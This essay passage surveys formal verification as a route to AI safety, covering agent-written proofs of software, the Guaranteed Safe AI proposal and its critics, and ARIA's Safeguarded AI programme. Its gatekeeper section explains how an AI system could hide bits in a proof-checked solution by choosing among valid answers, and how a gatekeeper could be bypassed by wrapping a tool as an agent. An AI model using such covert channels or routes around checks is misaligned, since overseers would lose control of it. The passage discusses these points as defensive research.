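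The project took four weeks, while the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, a program of about 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents benefited from Signal's earlier work on verifying parts of its code, and DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports.

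One project does report its cost. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to verify Curve25519-dalek, a widely used library for elliptic-curve cryptography, in 11.4 hours for $467. The original developers reported that three people had needed five months. Sun and colleagues gave their system the library's interface requirements and a trusted collection of arithmetic facts, so the comparison leaves out some of the work of deciding what to prove.

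In *SafeJIT* (2026), agents guided by one researcher also took four weeks to write an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run, along with its proof. The proof is about 75 times as long as the engine's C code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one author and parallel agents moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. In mathematics, agents found the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) and formalized the paper's entire development in Lean. The author chose the questions and checked the main statements.

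### Why software is easier to prove than a network

All these agents had a precise target and a structure to follow. CompCert4Lean had a complete proof to translate. Signal's protocol had published security arguments, and programmers had divided its code into functions with definite purposes. Even a simple loop suggests what to prove about it. If a loop adds up a list, the natural fact to prove is that after k steps the total equals the sum of the first k entries, which an agent can guess because a programmer wrote the loop to make it true.

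A prover gets no such hint from training, because nobody decides what any unit should compute. The proof about vancomycin doses follows the structure people designed only in the world model and the surrounding software, and it relies on a solver to check the network case by case.

There can be too many cases to write out in a proof. If each case took one line, a proof as long as Signal's could cover every combination of 22 undecided units. The dosing network has 192 hidden units, and it could be verified because the solver did not have to split them all. Theorems about worst-case complexity and convex relaxation apply to agents as well as to people.

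Making proofs easy to produce also doesn't determine what the system should do. DeepMind's researchers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, drew this lesson from Signal: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." They spent most of their effort on specifications, in a field where cryptographers had argued for decades about the right definitions. No comparable definitions exist for pedestrians or harmful advice. An agent could write a thousand candidate definitions, but someone would still have to judge which one matches the concept. Measurements, not proofs, are also needed to establish that a patient's body follows the equation for drug concentration.

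### What cheap proofs could change for networks

Much of the work around a network is ordinary software, where the gains should carry over directly. Agents could verify the code that converts sensor readings, prove rounding bounds for arithmetic libraries, and write a formal definition of ONNX. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that build verified checkers for untrusted solvers. The vancomycin proof needs such a checker in place of its axiom. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies the same principle to cryptographic code that Windows uses. Agents can write the proofs by any method, because Lean checks each one independently.

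An engineer who could get proofs easily might also design the system differently. In the numerical example above, a short piece of code could replace any proposed dose by the smaller of that dose and (20 − c)/0.0155 mg, where c is the measured concentration. The safety requirement would then hold for a network of any size, and the engineer would not need Marabou to check it. Sirman and colleagues describe a related technique, control barrier functions, which correct a controller's unsafe actions by solving a small optimization problem at each step. The remaining proofs involve the kind of code and mathematics that agents now handle well. The size of the network therefore matters less than sceptics assume, provided that someone can calculate a safe action from quantities the system can measure, which is possible for doses and distances but not for the text of a medical answer.

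Agents might even make progress on the weights themselves. The belief that trained networks lack usable structure rests partly on people's failure to find it. Most of the 432-parameter network is still unexplained, but few people have spent months on such a task. Agents can try thousands of irregular explanations and discard every one that fails a machine check. *SafeJIT* says that a proof 75 times as long as the code would be too much work for people but is feasible for agents, and the same may be true of long, ugly proofs about small networks. Vibecheck doesn't settle whether agents can find such explanations, because it combines known methods.

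Researchers could test this with the competition's new image benchmark. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks behind it. Researchers could give agents those cases, along with the weights, and have them look for counterexamples or for proofs that a small program can check. For comparison, they would give α,β-CROWN the same amount of additional compute. If the agents settled many more cases than the verifier did, and their proofs used facts about what the networks had learned, this would show that automated proof writing can help with the part of the problem that software proofs don't address.

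## The dispute over new foundations, engineering and other routes

The main advocates of proof as a route to AI safety want to verify what an AI system does to the world and leave the network that proposes its actions unverified. They do not expect to verify the weights of large language models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticizes their plans and calls those weights intractable to reason about. Two of the advocates, Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro, largely agree about the weights. The dispute is about whether this approach is possible and whether it requires new mathematics.

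### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for new foundations. It proposes that AI systems come with a world model, a safety specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model allows the proof to cover outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide, as well as the network's outputs.

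The vancomycin proof already has all three parts, but Dalrymple and colleagues have much wider uses in mind, including household robots, medical diagnosis and plans to stabilise the climate. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models, which experts may audit | Models proved consistent with physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
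| Specification (0 to 7) | None, human judges, or ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Formal rules for limited properties, or logic that uses networks to recognise concepts | Formal rules for comprehensive safety, or for everything people want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No guarantee, or tests | Automated searches, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | A proved bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read at level 10 |

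They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, which requires a known limit on what a search has missed after a finite time.

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Theory helped, but bridge builders could also choose shapes whose loads they knew how to calculate. Nobody chooses a network's weights that way, which is one reason to keep the network outside the proof.

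Much of the mathematics they want concerns uncertainty. Suppose a road is wet with probability 0.1, and a pedestrian may walk at any speed up to 2 metres per second. The probability of a wet road comes from weather records, but nobody knows how likely each walking speed is, so the model allows them all. Economists call this lack of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty. If a car avoids the pedestrian on a dry road whatever the pedestrian's speed within this range, but might not on a wet one, then the probability of a collision is provably at most 10%, as long as the pedestrian goes no faster than 2 metres per second.

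### Whether anyone can build an adequate world model

The proposal depends on the factual claim that, for the tasks that matter, there are models broad enough to include everything that really happens yet still narrow enough to permit useful actions.

Andrew Dickson doubts this in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, which Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson argues that a proof can apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world, and that predicting from it also requires detailed data about the world's current state. For example, engineers proved that a Mars lander's software would run correctly, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into working out directly what could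 go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it lets outsiders challenge the assumptions, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because the system needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a safety guarantee has to rule out every way. The system's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

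Ammann's better argument is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation. It works like the relaxations that verifiers use, but it approximates the world instead of the network. It also answers part of Dickson's objection about data, because a range of possible starting conditions can replace an exact measurement.

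The vancomycin example shows how uncertainty about a patient's distribution volume reduces the dose that can be proved safe. For a volume of 50 litres, a dose of 1,000 mg added at most 15.5 mg per litre, because the body eliminates some of the drug while it is still absorbing the rest. The concentration could safely rise by 12 mg per litre, so the largest safe dose was about 775 mg. If the volume could be anything from 40 to 60 litres, with the same rates of absorption and elimination, the dose would have to be safe at 40 litres, where the drug is most concentrated. The limit would then fall to about 620 mg, although a patient with a volume of 60 litres could safely take 930 mg. Without a lower limit on the volume, no dose above zero could be proved safe with the model.

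Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. That goes too far for drug doses, since 620 mg is still a useful dose. The objection is much more convincing for systems that talk to people, because nobody has a model that includes every reaction to a message and still permits useful messages. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, but thinks it suits subjects that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

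Hatfield-Dodds replies that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend feasibility, but about the dangers of general AI when they defend importance. Ammann answers that narrow applications can reduce general dangers by protecting power grids, water supplies and software from attack. These protections would limit the damage an AI system can do by certain routes, but they wouldn't make the system itself safe.

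One disagreement concerns machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds reads a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro as requiring such a machine to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, says he and Tegmark meant a simpler rule. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Engineers can specify this rule, but safety then depends on the board's judgement, and the machine cannot make a new sequence until the board approves it.

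Ammann defends a more ambitious rule for viruses. A program would model how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell. Ammann admits that this would also exclude some useful gene therapies. The rule would not cover poisons or crop diseases, and a guarantee would require a proved error bound for every predicted interaction.

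Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but not soon enough with models and specifications, which he considers the hardest part. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while experts audit the result. Agents have since written large proofs about software, which supports Dickson's expectation about proofs but leaves open the one about models and specifications. A proof checker can reject a wrong step, but it can't detect that a model leaves out something relevant, such as the drug already in a patient's blood.

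### Guarantees that are partial or probabilistic

According to Dickson, advocates mostly promise a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world, when rough estimates would be a more reasonable goal. Ammann calls this a false choice and describes three kinds of guarantee. A proof can show that two subsystems never run at the same time, that the probability of overheating is at most 1%, or that a calculation would approach the right probability if it ran for long enough. Ammann notes that the last kind does not make the current estimate trustworthy, because the calculation may have missed whole groups of possibilities.

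A probabilistic guarantee can also account for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. If a proof covers those steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. A useful guarantee for a year therefore requires a much smaller ε, justified by evidence about the world.

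Dickson expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a simple backup controller is always ready, such as full braking in a car. The main controller may do anything as long as the car stays, for the next two steps, in a state from which braking still prevents a collision. A verifier then has to look only two steps ahead, however complicated the main controller is.

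This makes the calculation shorter, but a mistake about the brakes' grip on the road would still invalidate all of these short proofs. Ammann therefore adds a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to the backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. A monitor is compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks that condition. However, safety then also depends on the monitor detecting an error before it causes harm.

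Partial guarantees are most useful against accidents. A machine that wrongly makes a dangerous sequence once in a million random requests is very reliable in ordinary use. But an attacker who finds a request that fails can use it again and again. Protecting against attackers requires a uniform guarantee, meaning that the probability bound holds for every request they can make.

### Enclosing the network or replacing it

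Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal as a hierarchy of components that each carry a proof, starting with sensors, memory and processors. The hierarchy includes hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of chips. Ordinary verified software would replace neural networks where possible. AI systems could write this software from scratch, or researchers could extract it from what a network has learned.

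Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some unverified networks would remain. The evidence supports him on recognising pedestrians. Extraction would work only if trained networks have descriptions short enough to write as programs, an assumption close to the one behind compact proofs and heuristic arguments. Dalrymple and colleagues see another possibility, that in some domains a model of the world may be simpler than a skilled policy for acting in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can explain how to play well in that space.

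For neural networks that remain in use, Omohundro proposes what he calls a gatekeeper. In his comment on Ammann's reply, he explains that the AI system may run any computation but must submit a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the solution if the check fails.

A system might still hide a message in a correct solution. If 1,024 programs meet a specification, the system can pass on ten bits of information by choosing among them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then pass on at most one bit, by giving the answer or withholding it. This works for a question such as "what is the largest prime factor of this number?", but most engineering problems have many acceptable answers. When uniqueness is too strict a requirement,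 Ammann suggests limiting the amount of choice.

Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. Long experience with security holes in unverified software supports this, but it doesn't show that we can find the missing proofs. The complexity results suggest that some true properties may have no short proof.

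The gatekeeper position holds only if a gatekeeper can recognise dangerous actions from quantities it can measure, and if every powerful AI system acts only through a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the boundary would last, because anyone can turn a tool that answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Omohundro agrees that the danger is real and worries that models small enough for a phone may be able to cause harm. He concludes that society needs infrastructure that such systems cannot subvert. Mathematics cannot ensure that everyone installs a gatekeeper, so this part of the proposal also needs laws or agreements.

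Dickson objects that a buyer also needs to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them and not a tampered copy. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These are engineering methods, but they must cover the whole chain from the factory to the user.

### Extending today's methods

One view is that the field needs more of the engineering that already works. People who build verifiers can point to steady progress: they now answer the ACAS Xu questions routinely, and shared formats and graphics processors have let them verify more kinds of network. Cordeiro and colleagues add that better languages would remove further obstacles.

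Faster hardware alone would not help this programme much. If a verifier had to examine every combination of undecided units, doubling its speed would let it handle one more unit, and a thousandfold speed-up ten more. The position therefore depends on trained networks staying far from the worst case as they grow, so that better bounds and certified training leave few units undecided. The competition results support this where few inputs vary, but the designers had to keep the vision transformers with 3,072 varying inputs tiny.

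In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also rely on engineering, but they change what the verifier has to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues credit the paper with 15 principles. These include specifying safety for the whole system when nobody can specify the network's task, replacing a network with a simpler abstraction, and automatically deriving what each component must guarantee to the others.

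A braking system shows how this can work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten pictures per second, or one every 2 metres. If an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead, the detector can miss it in 17 pictures in a row and still detect it at 26 metres, in time to stop. The network must therefore never miss a visible obstacle in more than 17 consecutive pictures.

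Engineers can calculate that number without defining an obstacle in pixels, and the requirement is much weaker than perfect recognition. But to prove that the network meets it for every possible street, they would still have to define which pictures contain a visible obstacle. They can instead measure how often the detector fails, which gives a probability for the conditions they tested. The approach depends on dividing the system so that each network has a requirement that someone can prove or measure reliably.

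### What ARIA funded and why it changed course

The largest attempt described here to supply the missing foundations is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started the programme as its director, and Ammann now directs it. ARIA (2024) announced a first funding call of £3.5 million, and the agency's list of funded projects later included 22 theory projects.

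At least nine of the 22 titles refer to category theory, which studies how structures and processes combine, or to its tools. A model of a power grid might join differential equations for a battery, on-off rules for a switch and probabilities for demand. A theory has to define what this combination means and establish when proofs about the parts remain valid together. Suppose one proof shows that a battery stays cool while the current is below 10 amps, and another shows that the controller keeps the current below 10 amps while the battery is cool. Each proof's assumption is the other's conclusion. The proofs can be combined if both conditions hold at the start and each condition, while it holds, guarantees the other for one step longer, but not if each proof relies on the other condition holding at the same moment.

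*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's current thesis, compares the aim with the relational model, which Edgar Codd introduced in 1970 and most business databases still use. The new language should describe systems with continuous, random or unknown behaviour, including those whose state takes infinitely many numbers to specify. It should also express requirements such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, a requirement that resembles the counterfactual definition of harm.

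These are new foundations for describing the world around a network. Only one of the 22 titles mentions neural network verification. Ammann treats networks as a practical problem for the language, because it can already represent continuous functions, including networks. Even complete success would not change the limits on convex relaxations or on learning from samples.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would train specialised AI systems to use its tools, but it cancelled the plan and moved the money to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without this money.

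It then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA says AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This weakens the case for any approach that relies on all powerful systems passing through a gatekeeper, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Ammann also says that work remains on showing that a proof belongs to the system in question, which was Dickson's objection.

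None of these changes came from a failed attempt to build a world model. The programme still lists energy grids, medical devices and supply chains as later targets. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. But the programme is due to end in 2027, and without the cancelled call there will be fewer tests of whether such models are good enough to support a guarantee.

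By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result. Successful attacks would show where the specifications or the assumptions about attackers were wrong. This is a demanding test of proofs about software, but it cannot show whether anyone can model a hospital patient or a city street well enough.
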